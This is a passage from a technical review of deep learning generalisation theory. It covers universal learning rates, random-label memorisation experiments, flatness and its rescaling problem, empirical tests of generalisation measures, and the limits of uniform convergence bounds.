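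Two harder tasks, which needed a hidden layer, gave similar results, although the evidence for an exponential curve was weaker. All the measured curves lay below the theoretical bounds, and the real-valued ones were within a small constant factor of the tighter bound. Cohn and Tesauro concluded that worst-case bounds might be more relevant to average performance than people had realised.

In the first pair, the network has 51 parameters and a VC dimension of 51 with either kind of input, so the bound is the same for both. The error curves differ because the data differ, and no bound that depends only on n and the VC dimension could predict the difference.

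### Rates for one fixed source of data

Bousquet and colleagues cite these experiments as a reason to study how error changes when the data source stays the same and the training set grows, as happens in practice. The classical theory allows the worst source to differ for each training set size, so its error curve may not be the learning curve of any real problem.

Suppose two spam filters disagree only on invoices, which make up a share ε of the mail, and one of the filters is perfect. An algorithm chooses between them using n labelled emails. If those include an invoice, it picks the perfect filter, and otherwise it picks one at random. Its expected error is ½ · ε · (1 − ε)^n, which falls exponentially with n for any fixed ε.

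| Share of invoices | Error after 100 emails | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.18% | 0.00002% | almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.045% | 0.018% | 0.000002% |
| 0.01% | 0.0050% | 0.0045% | 0.0018% |

The largest values in the three columns are 0.18%, 0.018% and 0.0018%. The worst-case error therefore falls only as 1/n, although the error for any fixed share of invoices falls exponentially.

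Universal learning is the study of rates that hold for every source of data but with constants that may depend on the source. A class is universally learnable at rate r(n) if some algorithm has an expected error of at most C · r(cn) for every source on which the class contains models with error as close to zero as we like, where C and c can differ between sources. Bousquet and colleagues proved that, apart from trivial classes, only three rates are possible:

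- Exponential, e^(−n). Every finite class has this rate.
- Linear, 1/n. An example is the class of rules that label a number 1 if it is at or above some threshold.
- Arbitrarily slow. The class of all possible rules is an example. Some algorithm eventually learns any of them, but nobody can say in advance how long it will take.

The distinction between the first two depends on a game in which an opponent picks an input, the learner predicts its label, and the opponent declares the prediction wrong. All the labels so far must be consistent with some model in the class. With thresholds, the opponent can always pick a number between the largest input labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1, so it can go on forever. If the opponent has a plan for continuing forever, the rate cannot be exponential. VC dimension does not determine whether the rate is exponential, since some classes with an infinite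 VC dimension still have an exponential rate.

This theory allows the exponential rate that Cohn and Tesauro measured with binary inputs, but it does not explain why that rate appeared after so few examples. Inputs of 50 zeros and ones can take only 2^50 values, so there are finitely many ways to label them and the rate is exponential. With real-valued inputs the rate is 1/n. But the proof for finite classes works by ruling out every imperfect model, and some linear rules differ from the majority rule on only one of the 2^50 inputs. Ruling those out would take more than a quadrillion examples, while the measured curve was already exponential with fewer than 500.

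Later work removed the assumption of a perfect model and instead measured the gap between the algorithm's error and that of the best model in the class. For any class with a finite VC dimension, the best worst-case rate for this gap is 1/√n. Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, found four possible rates for a fixed source: exponential for finite classes, almost exponential, faster than 1/√n by an amount that nobody can specify in advance, and arbitrarily slow.

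These are the rates of the best possible algorithms. Choosing a model with the fewest training errors can be slower. When a perfect model exists, *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Hanneke and Xu, 2024) shows that this method has a rate of log(n)/n for some classes, which is never the best possible rate. When a perfect model is not assumed to exist, *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (Hanneke and Xu, 2025) shows that the method's rate is either exponential, faster than 1/√n, or arbitrarily slow.

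We cannot put numbers into a universal rate as we did with the classical bounds. *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (2026) explains that the constants absorb the size of the class and must depend on the data source, which we don't know. The image network with 32-bit parameters belongs to a finite class, so an exponential rate is possible in theory. But the union-bound proof for finite classes gives a nontrivial bound only when n exceeds ln|H|/ε, where ε is the smallest population error the proof has to rule out. For this network, that threshold is more than 36 million images.

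### Why measured curves can fall more slowly than the bound

A bound proportional to 1/√n is a power law with an exponent of 0.5. Error curves for large networks usually fall more slowly, and most of the exponents Hestness and colleagues measured were below 0.35. This does not contradict the theorem, because the bound limits the gap between training and population error, while a scaling law describes the error or loss itself. For example, when a language model reads each training text only once, its loss on a new batch, measured before it learns from that batch, is effectively a test on unseen text. There is therefore almost no gap, yet the loss continues to fall as the model reads more. Scaling studies also often enlarge the model along with the data, whereas the bound assumes a fixed hypothesis class.

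If the image network's gap of 14.25 points shrank with an exponent of only 0.1, the classical bound would fall faster than the gap. But the bound starts 134 times higher, so the two would not meet until the training set reached about 10 billion images. The classical bound for a large network is therefore far too high at realistic sample sizes because of its constant, even though it falls faster than most measured learning curves. Universal learning allows even faster rates but leaves the constants unknown, so it does not explain why the network's gap is only 14 points with 50,000 images.

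## Training on random labels and other controlled experiments

The classical bounds cover every setting of a network's weights, including settings that training would never reach. If gradient descent reached only a small, well-behaved subset of these settings, a bound for that subset could be much lower. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training networks on random labels, which have no pattern to learn. Other researchers have since removed suspected causes of generalisation one at a time, such as the randomness in stochastic gradient descent, to see whether networks still generalise.

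### The random-label experiment

Zhang and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images. They kept the networks and training settings the same and changed only the data:

- True labels: the original data.
- Partly corrupted labels: each image has a fixed probability of getting a random class as its label.
- Random labels: every image gets a random class.
- Shuffled pixels: the pixels of all training and test images move to new positions, in the same way for every image.
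- Random pixels: the pixels of each image move in a different way.
- Gaussian noise: random pixels with the same mean and variance replace the photographs.

The random labels stayed the same throughout training, so a network could memorise them. The table shows results for networks trained without any safeguards against overfitting. Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image.

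| Data and network | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small Inception | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| CIFAR-10, small AlexNet | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| CIFAR-10, perceptron with three hidden layers | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| CIFAR-10, perceptron with one hidden layer | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |
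| ImageNet, Inception V3 | 99.53% | 59.80% | 95.20% | 0.11% |

The networks trained on random labels did no better on new images than random guessing, which would get 10% right on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. They still fitted the training labels almost perfectly, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images of pure noise. The loss started to fall sooner on noise than on photographs with random labels, perhaps because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of the same class do.

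When only some of the labels were corrupted, the networks again fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew. At intermediate levels of corruption, the networks therefore learned something from the correct labels while memorising the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the reason these networks are easy to train cannot be the reason they generalise, since they are also easy to train on random labels.

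### What the result rules out

Suppose a theorem limits the generalisation gap to B, and B depends only on the class of models, the training procedure and the number of examples. All three are the same for true and random labels, so B must be the same too. The small Inception network has a gap of 90.22 points on random labels, so B must be at least about 90. The gap on true labels is only 14.25 points, so no theorem of this kind can give a bound close to it.

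The argument holds only if training fits the random labels. A procedure that failed to fit them would have about 90% error on both the training and the test images, so its gap would be near zero, and B could then be low.

VC dimension applies to yes/no labels, so we merge the ten classes into two groups of five. A network that fits random ten-class labels then also fits random yes/no labels. If training could reach fewer than 5% of all yes/no labellings of the 50,000 images, the experiment would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding. We can therefore be 95% confident that training can reach at least 5% of them. By the formula that limits how many labellings a set of networks can produce, the networks that training can reach must have a VC dimension of at least about 24,800. The VC bound for 50,000 images is then at least 109 percentage points, so it is not useful even when we count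 only those networks.

Rademacher complexity also stays close to its maximum of 1, even if the class contains only the networks that training can reach, because training can fit random labels.

Uniform stability also fails to explain generalisation, because it does not depend on the labels. Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Yoram Singer proved that stochastic gradient descent is stable if it takes few enough steps. But Zhang and colleagues, who include Hardt and Recht, note that this result allows very few passes through the data. Weaker forms of stability do depend on the labels, but researchers have found them hard to use.

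The argument does not apply to explanations that use the data or the trained weights, because these can differ between true and random labels. For example, training might tend to find the simplest rule that fits the data. The random-label experiment is compatible with this explanation, because the simplest rule that fits random labels may be a complicated one.

### Training without regularisation

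Regularisation means changing the training procedure to reduce overfitting. Zhang and colleagues tested three common forms: weight decay; dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step; and data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the images, such as cropped or brightened ones.

On ImageNet, test accuracy was 77.84% with all three forms of regularisation and 59.80% with none. The error rate nearly doubled without regularisation, but the network was still far better than chance. Data augmentation alone gave 72.95%, about three quarters of the improvement from using all three. Without regularisation, test accuracy peaked at 63.16% during training and then fell, so stopping early could have helped a little. On CIFAR-10, stopping early made no difference.

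On CIFAR-10, the design of the network affected test accuracy more than regularisation did. Turning off weight decay and random cropping lowered the small Inception network's test accuracy by 3.3 points. The perceptron with three hidden layers has slightly more parameters than Inception and also fits the training set perfectly, but its test accuracy is 33 points lower.

Regularisation also did not prevent memorisation. With dropout and weight decay, the ImageNet network still fitted 91% of the random labels. On CIFAR-10 with weight decay, Inception fitted all the random labels, but AlexNet failed to. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling the generalisation gap.

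### Whether the result was new

Some researchers regard the paper as the end of theorists' search for a measure of capacity, such as one based on the size of the weights, by which large networks would count as simple. The random-label result showed that no measure of the model class or the training procedure alone could explain why the networks generalise.

Others found the random-label result unsurprising because they already knew of flexible methods that fit any labels and still predict well. The nearest-neighbour rule gives an image the label of the most similar training image. It makes no mistakes on the training set, whatever the labels, because each training image is most similar to itself. Yet nearest-neighbour methods misclassify only about 3% of the MNIST test digits.

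Zhang and colleagues themselves showed that much simpler models than neural networks can interpolate and generalise. A kernel method scores a new image x by comparing it with every training image:

f(x) = α₁k(x₁, x) + … + αₙk(xₙ, x)

Here k measures the similarity of two images. Choosing the weights α to fit the training labels exactly means solving n linear equations, which is normally possible for any labels. On MNIST, this gave a test error of 1.2%, or 0.6% with the images preprocessed by a standard filter, and regularisation did not improve either result. The solution has the smallest weights, by one measure, of all exact fits of this form. But the filter halved the error while raising this measure from about 220 to 390, so small weights alone do not explain which model generalises better.

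Calling the paper the end of a research programme overstates its effect if the programme includes bounds that use the data or the trained weights, since many theorists went on to develop such bounds. But the nearest-neighbour rule does not make the result trivial, because it gave no reason to expect that gradient descent, at its usual settings, could fit more than a million random labels. A low bound for the networks that training can reach was possible only if gradient descent could not fit such labels.

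When the paper was republished in *Communications of the ACM* in 2021, the researchers presented the experiment as a test for any proposed measure of generalisation. If a measure has the same value for a network trained on true labels and one trained on random labels, it cannot explain why only the first generalises. They added that a full mathematical account was still lacking. The accompanying commentary, *Why Don't Today's Deep Nets Overfit to Their Training Data?*, credits the paper with raising the question that now drives deep learning theory.

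### Patterns before exceptions

A network that can memorise random labels might also memorise true ones. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues used MNIST and CIFAR-10 to compare training on real data with training on noise.

Researchers trained a network 100 times from different starting weights, each time for a single pass through the data, and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. On real data, the network got some examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. When noise replaced the images, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. If the network had memorised the real examples one by one, they should also have been about equally hard. The easy ones probably share patterns that the network learns early.

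The researchers also replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels with random ones and tracked accuracy during training. If 20% of the labels are random, about a tenth of those will be correct by chance, so a network that has learned the true pattern perfectly and memorised nothing agrees with 82% of the training labels. To reach 100%, it has to memorise the wrong labels, which can worsen its predictions for similar images. Consistent with this, accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted the whole training set, then fell as they fitted the rest.

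Arpit and colleagues measured complexity by the share of images whose predicted class would change after an alteration to the pixels too small for a person to notice. This share rose sharply when a network moved from learning the correct labels to memorising the random ones. As the number of examples increased, the time needed to fit the whole training set grew much faster on noise than on real data, where a new example often repeats a pattern the network has already learned.

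A suitable amount of dropout limited a network's ability to fit random labels but didn't lower its accuracy on real data. This narrows the argument from random labels, because a bound has to be at least 90 points only for training procedures that fit random labels completely. But Zhang and colleagues' networks generalised without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

Arpit and colleagues conclude that any useful measure of a network's capacity has to depend on the data. Their experiments show that networks learn patterns first, but the researchers say it remains unclear why.

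Memorising is not always harmful. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) describes a theory by Vitaly Feldman, which starts from the observation that many examples in real data sets have features that occur only once. A network has to memorise such an example to classify it correctly, because no shared pattern covers it. If the training set has one photograph of a rare dog breed, memorising its label may help the network classify the next photograph of that breed. Researchers disagree about which parts of a network store memorised examples, according to *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025).

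### Training without gradient noise

Many researchers believed that gradient noise, the randomness from training on small batches, steers networks towards solutions that generalise. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues tested this by training ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 and computing every gradient from all 50,000 training images. They changed the training procedure step by step.

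| Training procedure | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|
| Batches of 128 images, 300 passes through the data | 95.70% |
| Full data at every step, 300 passes | 75.42% |
| 3,000 passes, with adjusted learning rates | 87.36% |
| The same, with a limit on the size of each gradient | 93.85% |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and a higher learning rate | 95.54% |
| The same, with the penalty computed on groups of 32 images instead of 128 | 95.68% |

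The drop to 75.42% seems to come mostly from poor optimisation rather than from the lack of noise. With the full data, 300 passes give only 300 steps, compared with 117,000 with small batches, and the network didn't fit the training data well either. Training for longer and limiting the size of the gradients, which mainly make optimisation work better, closed about 90% of the difference.

The gradient penalty closed the rest. Earlier theoretical work had found that stochastic gradient descent approximately minimises

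loss + (η/4) × the average of ‖gradient on one batch‖² over all batches

where η is the learning rate. The extra term favours weights at which the gradient is small on every batch, not just on average. Geiping and colleagues added this term explicitly, and computed it on fixed groups of images so that it introduced no randomness. They therefore removed the noise but put back one of its effects. Noise is not necessary for good generalisation in this setting, but the preference it creates may account for the last two points of accuracy.

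The procedure still used randomly altered copies of the images. Without them, full-data training reached 89.17% accuracy, while small-batch training reached 84.32% at the original settings and 90.07% after retuning. With ten fixed altered copies of each image and no other randomness, full-data training reached 95.11% and small-batch training 95.20%. Most of the other image networks tested gave similar results. But all the experiments used CIFAR-10, and full-data training takes too much computation to be a practical alternative.

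### Networks found by guessing

Full-data training still uses gradients, but *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tested a method without them, called guess and check. The method draws every weight at random between −1 and 1, keeps the network if it classifies all the training examples correctly, and otherwise tries again. Every setting of the weights that fits the training examples is equally likely to be chosen, so the method finds each type of solution in proportion to how much of the weight space it fills.

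Guessing weights until a network fits its training data is feasible only for tiny training sets. Labelling 32 images by coin toss would get them all right about once in 4.3 billion attempts. Chiang and colleagues used LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 parameters, and 2 to 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. They showed that some weights fit the training images but misclassify all 10,000 test images. Yet the networks they found by guessing did about as well on test images as networks trained by gradient descent. They proposed the volume hypothesis, that solutions that generalise well fill much more of the weight space than solutions that don't, so almost any method of finding a fit will tend to find a good one.

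One weakness of the comparison is that the researchers included only networks with similar training loss after rescaling the weights. They acknowledged that gradient descent did much better without this restriction, because most guessed networks had a higher loss.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a further problem with starting gradient descent from weights between −1 and 1. The loss becomes tiny as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly, so training almost stops there. With 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, gradient descent reached an average test accuracy of 83.6%, against 82.8% for guessing. With standard, smaller starting weights, it reached 96.3%. Smaller weights did not improve guessing, because rescaling all the weights in a layer leaves LeNet's classifications unchanged. When Peleg and Hein started gradient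 descent from guessed networks that already fitted the training images, test accuracy rose in almost all cases. Gradient descent therefore does more than find a typical fit, at least with so few examples.

They also found that wider networks did better with gradient descent but not with guessing, while deeper networks did no better with gradient descent and worse with guessing. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* is a theoretical study of matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network. It found that guessing generalises worse as width grows and better as depth grows, so the effect of size on guessing seems to depend on the kind of model.

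The amount of data may matter as well. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, with training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images in ten classes. They used a method from physics that, rather than guessing at random, moves through the possible weights and avoids combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. This let them estimate how many weight settings produce each combination, and so the most likely test accuracy of a setting chosen at random from those that fit the training set perfectly. Gradient descent's advantage over such a random fit generally shrank as the training set grew. This could explain why Peleg and Hein found a large advantage with at most 32 images, while a study with more data had supported the volume hypothesis. But 600 images are only 1% of the MNIST training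 set, and the weights of networks in ordinary use aren't restricted to two values.

If good solutions do fill most of the space, the network's design is a likely reason. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that Chiang and colleagues' result also holds with a different loss function, but disappears with a network designed to have no preference for simple functions.

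## Whether measures taken from trained networks track test error

The random-label experiments did not rule out explanations based on the trained weights. After 2016, many theorists therefore looked for a measure, computed from a trained network and its training data, that would be small when the network generalises and large when it doesn't. Some of these measures come from proved bounds and others from experiments.

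### Four measures

Suppose a network's layers have weight matrices W₁ to W_L, which started training at W₁⁰ to W_L⁰. Several measures also use the margin, which is the score for the right answer minus the highest other score. If a photograph of a cat scores 7 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and less for everything else, its margin is 3. We write γ for a margin that nearly all the training examples reach.

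**Spectral norm over margin.** The spectral norm ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which a layer can lengthen any input. The measure multiplies these factors and divides by the margin:

‖W₁‖ × … × ‖W_L‖ / γ

The product limits how much the scores can change when the image changes. If the product is small compared with the margin, the image can change a lot before its label does, so the network can't have fitted each training image separately. In 2017 Peter Bartlett, Dylan Foster and Matus Telgarsky proved a bound on the generalisation gap that contains the ratio of the product to the margin, multiplied by a term for how far the weights moved in training and divided by √n.

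**Path norm.** A path runs from one input through one unit in each layer to one output. The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each path, adds the products for all paths and takes the square root. For example, if a network has two paths, with weights 1 and 3 on one and 2 and 1 on the other, its path norm is √(9 + 4), or about 3.6. A small path norm means no combination of inputs can have a very large effect on the output.

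The **distance from the starting weights** is the straight-line distance √(‖W₁ − W₁⁰‖² + … + ‖W_L − W_L⁰‖²), where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The starting weights are random and contain no information about the data, so a network that stays close to them cannot have stored much about individual examples.

**Flatness.** A solution is flat if the weights can change a lot before the training loss rises, and sharp if they can't. One measure of sharpness is 1/σ, where σ is the size of the largest random noise that can be added to the weights while keeping the training error below 10%. Another uses the most harmful change of a given size instead of random noise. The weights of a flat solution can be written with fewer digits, so the solution has a short description and is less likely to fit the data by luck. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this idea in 1997. It became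 popular again after Nitish Keskar and colleagues found in 2016 that training with large batches led to sharper solutions and higher test error.

### The rescaling objection to flatness

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that the usual definitions of flatness depend on how a network's weights are scaled, even though rescaling them can leave its predictions unchanged. For example, the network f(x) = v · max(ux, 0) has one ReLU unit and two positive weights, u and v. On a single training example with input 1 and correct answer 1, its squared error is (uv − 1)², so all pairs of weights with uv = 1 fit the example perfectly and compute the same function.

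- With u = 1 and v = 1, adding 0.1 to v changes the output from 1 to 1.1, and the loss rises to 0.01.
- With u = 10 and v = 0.1, adding 0.1 to v changes the output from 1 to 2, and the loss rises to 1.

The two networks give the same answer to every input, so they have the same population error, but the second solution is much sharper. The curvature of the loss in its steepest direction is 2(u² + v²), which is 4 for the first solution and about 200 for the second. Dinh and colleagues proved that rescaling can make the curvature of a ReLU network as large as we like. Defining flatness by the volume of the surrounding low-loss region also fails, because that volume is infinite for every solution, so all of them count as equally flat.

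One fix is to measure sharpness by changing each weight in proportion to its size. Raising both weights by 10% gives an output of 1.21 for either solution, so both have the same sharpness by this measure. This does not answer the whole objection, because Dinh and colleagues also showed that describing the same function with different parameters can change the geometry of the loss. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that on artificial tasks both sharp and flat networks can generalise perfectly.

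Flatness is therefore not necessary for generalisation. It could still predict generalisation well if, among the solutions that training normally finds, the flatter ones generalise better. Only experiments on trained networks can show whether they do.

### Ranking thousands of networks

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested more than 40 measures on convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They varied seven settings (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and the optimiser, which is the rule for updating the weights), with three values for each, giving 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. They trained every network until its loss fell to about 0.01, because otherwise a measure could score well just by reflecting how closely each network had fitted the training data. With repeated runs and a second data set of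 house numbers, they trained over 10,000 networks in total.

They scored each measure with Kendall's τ, which considers every pair of networks:

τ = (share of pairs that the measure and the gap put in the same order) − (share they put in opposite orders)

τ is 1 for a perfect measure and 0 for a useless one. But deeper networks in this study had smaller gaps, so a measure that detected depth and otherwise guessed at random would still score 0.362. The researchers therefore added a controlled score, which compares only networks that differ in a single setting and then averages over the seven settings. The same measure scores 0.11 on this test.

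| Measure | τ over all pairs | Controlled score |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance from the starting weights | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Size of the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| PAC-Bayes measure | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Worst-case sharpness, scaled to the weights | 0.484 | 0.516 |
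| The true gap with random noise added | 0.714 | 0.487 |

The PAC-Bayes measure combines the size of the weights with how much random noise they tolerate. The last row gives the score for estimates of each network's generalisation gap that are typically off by two percentage points. Scaled sharpness did slightly better than these estimates on the controlled test.

The spectral bound ranked only about 23% of all pairs of networks correctly, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. Much of this is due to depth. Each additional layer multiplies the bound's product of norms by another factor, but the deeper networks in this study had smaller gaps between training and test error. Dropout also increased the norms but reduced the gap.

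A measure can score well on average and still fail for particular settings. Unscaled worst-case sharpness had a controlled score of 0.398 but scored −0.359 for changes in dropout. The path norm scored 0.934 for depth but only 0.049 for the learning rate, so it predicted the effect of changing the learning rate barely better than a coin toss.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether a measure gives any information about the gap beyond what the settings give. They calculated how much it helps to predict which of two networks has the larger gap when up to two of the settings are known, and took the lowest result as its score. On a scale from 0 to 1, scaled sharpness scored 0.054, the highest of the measures they reported. An estimate made by adding a typical error of five points to the true gap scored 0.050, so even the best measure was about as informative as a rough estimate. The networks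 were small, and the researchers left out data augmentation because many networks could not fit augmented data closely enough.

### Requiring a measure to work everywhere

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) scored each measure by its worst result instead of its average, because a theory that explains generalisation should not fail completely when one ordinary setting changes.

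The researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10 and the Street View House Numbers dataset, varying the width, depth, learning rate and training-set size. Each test compared two configurations that differed in one respect, such as 3 layers against 4. Ten networks per configuration, each trained from a different random seed, gave 100 pairs per test. The researchers dropped tests in which the two configurations' gaps between training and test error were too similar to distinguish from chance. A measure's sign-error is the share of pairs it puts in the wrong order, with more weight on pairs whose gaps differ more. Its robust sign-error is its highest sign-error in any remaining test.

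None of the 24 measures was robust. After more than 1.6 million comparisons, every measure had at least one test in which it got the direction of the change wrong for all the pairs. How often they failed depended on the setting:

- Training-set size: most measures correctly predicted that more data would reduce the gap. A few based on the size of the weights sometimes grew with more data, mostly in shallow, narrow networks.
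- Depth: many measures failed in most of the tests. One flatness measure did well when depth rose from 3 to 4 but failed completely from 4 to 5, and nearly all its failures came from CIFAR-10.
- Width: of 4,000 tests, only 328 remained after the researchers removed those dominated by chance, because width hardly affected the gap. Every measure still had a robust sign-error close to 1.
- Learning rate: measures based on norms did better than the others.

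Judging a measure by its worst result among hundreds of tests is harsh if someone only wants a rough guide. Both studies found that, on average, the path norm and some flatness measures do fairly well and spectral measures do poorly. But the failures on individual tests are hard to dismiss as noise, since the researchers had removed the noisy tests. They also found no measure that predicted the effect of depth on CIFAR-10 much better than chance, even on average. Jiang and colleagues had found several that did, using different networks and settings.

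Dziugaite and colleagues use a linear classifier to explain how a measure can predict the gap between training and test error without causing it. A support vector machine chooses the smallest weights that put every training example on the right side of the boundary with a margin of at least 1. If some examples lie close to the boundary, the weights have to be large, and their size appears in a valid bound on the classifier's error. But multiplying all the weights by ten after training doesn't change any of its predictions, so the size of the weights cannot cause the error. Their size reflects the data only because the algorithm chose the smallest weights that met the margin requirement, so the same size may mean something else under a different training procedure.

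### Changing the optimiser

In the position paper *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, Zhang and Louis (2025) tested whether such measures track test error by changing the training procedure in ways that barely affected that error. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They compared two optimizers: stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one, and Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight.

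The test error curves were similar under three optimiser settings, but the path norms were very different. With SGD and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm was about 100,000 on the smallest training sets and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it fluctuated around 0.1. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, it was again between 100,000 and a million before falling by four orders of magnitude.

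The same problem appeared when they replaced some labels with wrong ones. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, the path norm fell as the share of wrong labels rose. At a learning rate of 0.1, it was close to zero and rose with the share of wrong labels. Someone using the path norm to judge the difficulty of the data would reach opposite conclusions at the two learning rates.

Another experiment used 10,000 MNIST digits. Shuffling the pixels of each image independently removes nearly everything the network could learn from it, so a measure of generalisation should rise sharply.

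| Images | Optimiser | Test error | Path norm | PAC-Bayes measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | SGD | 2.2% | 2,980 | 15.4 |
| Original | Adam | 1.6% | 0.17 | 4.5 |
| Shuffled independently | SGD | 46.0% | 117 | 13.8 |
| Shuffled independently | Adam | 43.7% | 0.08 | 4.2 |

On the original images, switching from SGD to Adam reduced the path norm by a factor of about 17,000 and changed test error by 0.6 percentage points. With either optimiser, both measures fell when the shuffling raised the error to near the level of random guessing between two classes.

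The PAC-Bayes measure is the one in Jiang and colleagues' table, where it did fairly well:

√( (‖w‖² / 4σ² + ln(n/δ) + 10) / n )

Here ‖w‖ is the combined size of all the weights, σ is the amount of noise they tolerate, and 1 − δ is the confidence level. This PAC-Bayes bound was less sensitive to the optimiser and the learning rate than the path norm. But it had nearly the same value for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 at each training-set size, although test error was much higher on CIFAR-10 and fell more slowly with more data. A different PAC-Bayes bound, based on the functions a network tends to compute before training, distinguished the three data sets.

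Zhang and Louis also inflated the PAC-Bayes measure deliberately. In some networks with normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through them, multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves every output unchanged. The researchers proved that training such networks with an exponentially growing learning rate, and weight decay adjusted to match, gives the same function at every step as ordinary training but with ever larger weights. When they trained networks this way, the measure rose by many orders of magnitude and test error hardly changed.

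Zhang and Louis accept the objection that a useful measure should respond to the optimiser, which can affect the function the network learns, but argue that the measure should not change greatly when the predictions hardly change. Their results support this criticism of the path norm, since a factor of 17,000 is out of proportion to a difference of 0.6 points. The results also fit Jiang and colleagues' breakdown, in which the path norm scored 0.153 for changes of optimiser, meaning it put about 58% of pairs in the right order. The path norm's good average came largely from depth, which Zhang and Louis did not vary in these experiments.

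### Bounds that grow with more data

The spectral bound does not even correctly describe the effect of more training data, though most measures do. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained five-layer networks on 128 to 32,768 MNIST digits. They trained each network until 99% of its training examples had a margin of at least 10, so the margin could not explain differences between training-set sizes.

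Test error fell in proportion to n^(−0.43), where n is the number of training examples, but the distance from the starting weights grew at least as fast as n^0.4 and the product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to n. Bounds that contain these quantities divide by √n, but they still rose at least as fast as n^0.68. Ten times as much data therefore cut the test error to 37% of its previous value and multiplied the bounds by at least 4.8. The classical bound based on the number of parameters, by contrast, falls as data are added.

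The networks in this experiment trained on one example at a time, and the bounds were better with larger batches. Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that uniform convergence itself was at fault, though a better measure of the weights might remove the problem.

### A classifier that generalises and a mirrored sample

Researchers usually responded to the random-label experiments by applying uniform convergence only to the networks that training produces. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a linear classifier for which even this restriction does not give a useful bound.

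Each example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and many features. The first feature carries the signal and equals 2y/√n. The other D features are pure noise, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 32/D. The learning algorithm starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step, which gives

w = y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ

The classifier predicts the sign of w · x, so it is right whenever y(w · x) is positive. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and a million noise features.

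- For a new example, the signal contributes 4 to y(w · x). Its noise is unrelated to the noise in the training examples, so the noise features contribute a random amount with mean zero and a standard deviation of about 1. The classifier errs only if this amount is below −4, which happens about once in 25,000 cases.
- For a training example, w contains a copy of that example's own noise. Multiplying this copy by itself contributes about 32, so the total is about 36 and the classifier is right.
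- For a mirrored training example, with the same label and signal but every noise feature multiplied by −1, the copy contributes about −32. The total is about −28, so the classifier is wrong.

The classifier therefore labels every training example and nearly every new example correctly, but gets every mirrored example wrong. The mirrored sample of 1,000 examples is exactly as probable as the original, because the noise has mean zero and is as likely to be positive as negative.

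A two-sided uniform convergence guarantee with 95% confidence may fail on at most 5% of possible samples. On each of the rest, it must bound the gap between sample error and population error for every classifier that the algorithm could return from any of them. The excluded samples and their mirror images make up at most 10% of the total, so for at least 90% of samples the guarantee must hold for both the sample and its mirror image. The classifier trained on such a sample has almost zero population error but 100% error on the mirror image, so the bound cannot be much below 100 percentage points.

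This bound covers only classifiers that the algorithm actually produces, nearly all of which have a tiny population error. Restricting the class further would not make the bound smaller. The earlier argument about two samples of photographs, by contrast, relied on weights that training might never find.

### Two spheres

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a neural network trained in the standard way. The network had one hidden layer of 100,000 ReLU units, and they trained it to predict which of two spheres a point came from. The spheres were in 1,000 dimensions and had the same centre, with radii of 1 and 1.1. The training sets contained between 4,096 and 65,536 points.

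Test error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. To make a mirrored sample, the researchers moved each training point straight to the other sphere and switched its label. The new sample has the same distribution as the original, but the network misclassified every point in it, even with about 60,000 points. In plots, the decision boundary bent around each training point far enough to include the nearest point on the other sphere. Near new points, it mostly ran between the spheres.

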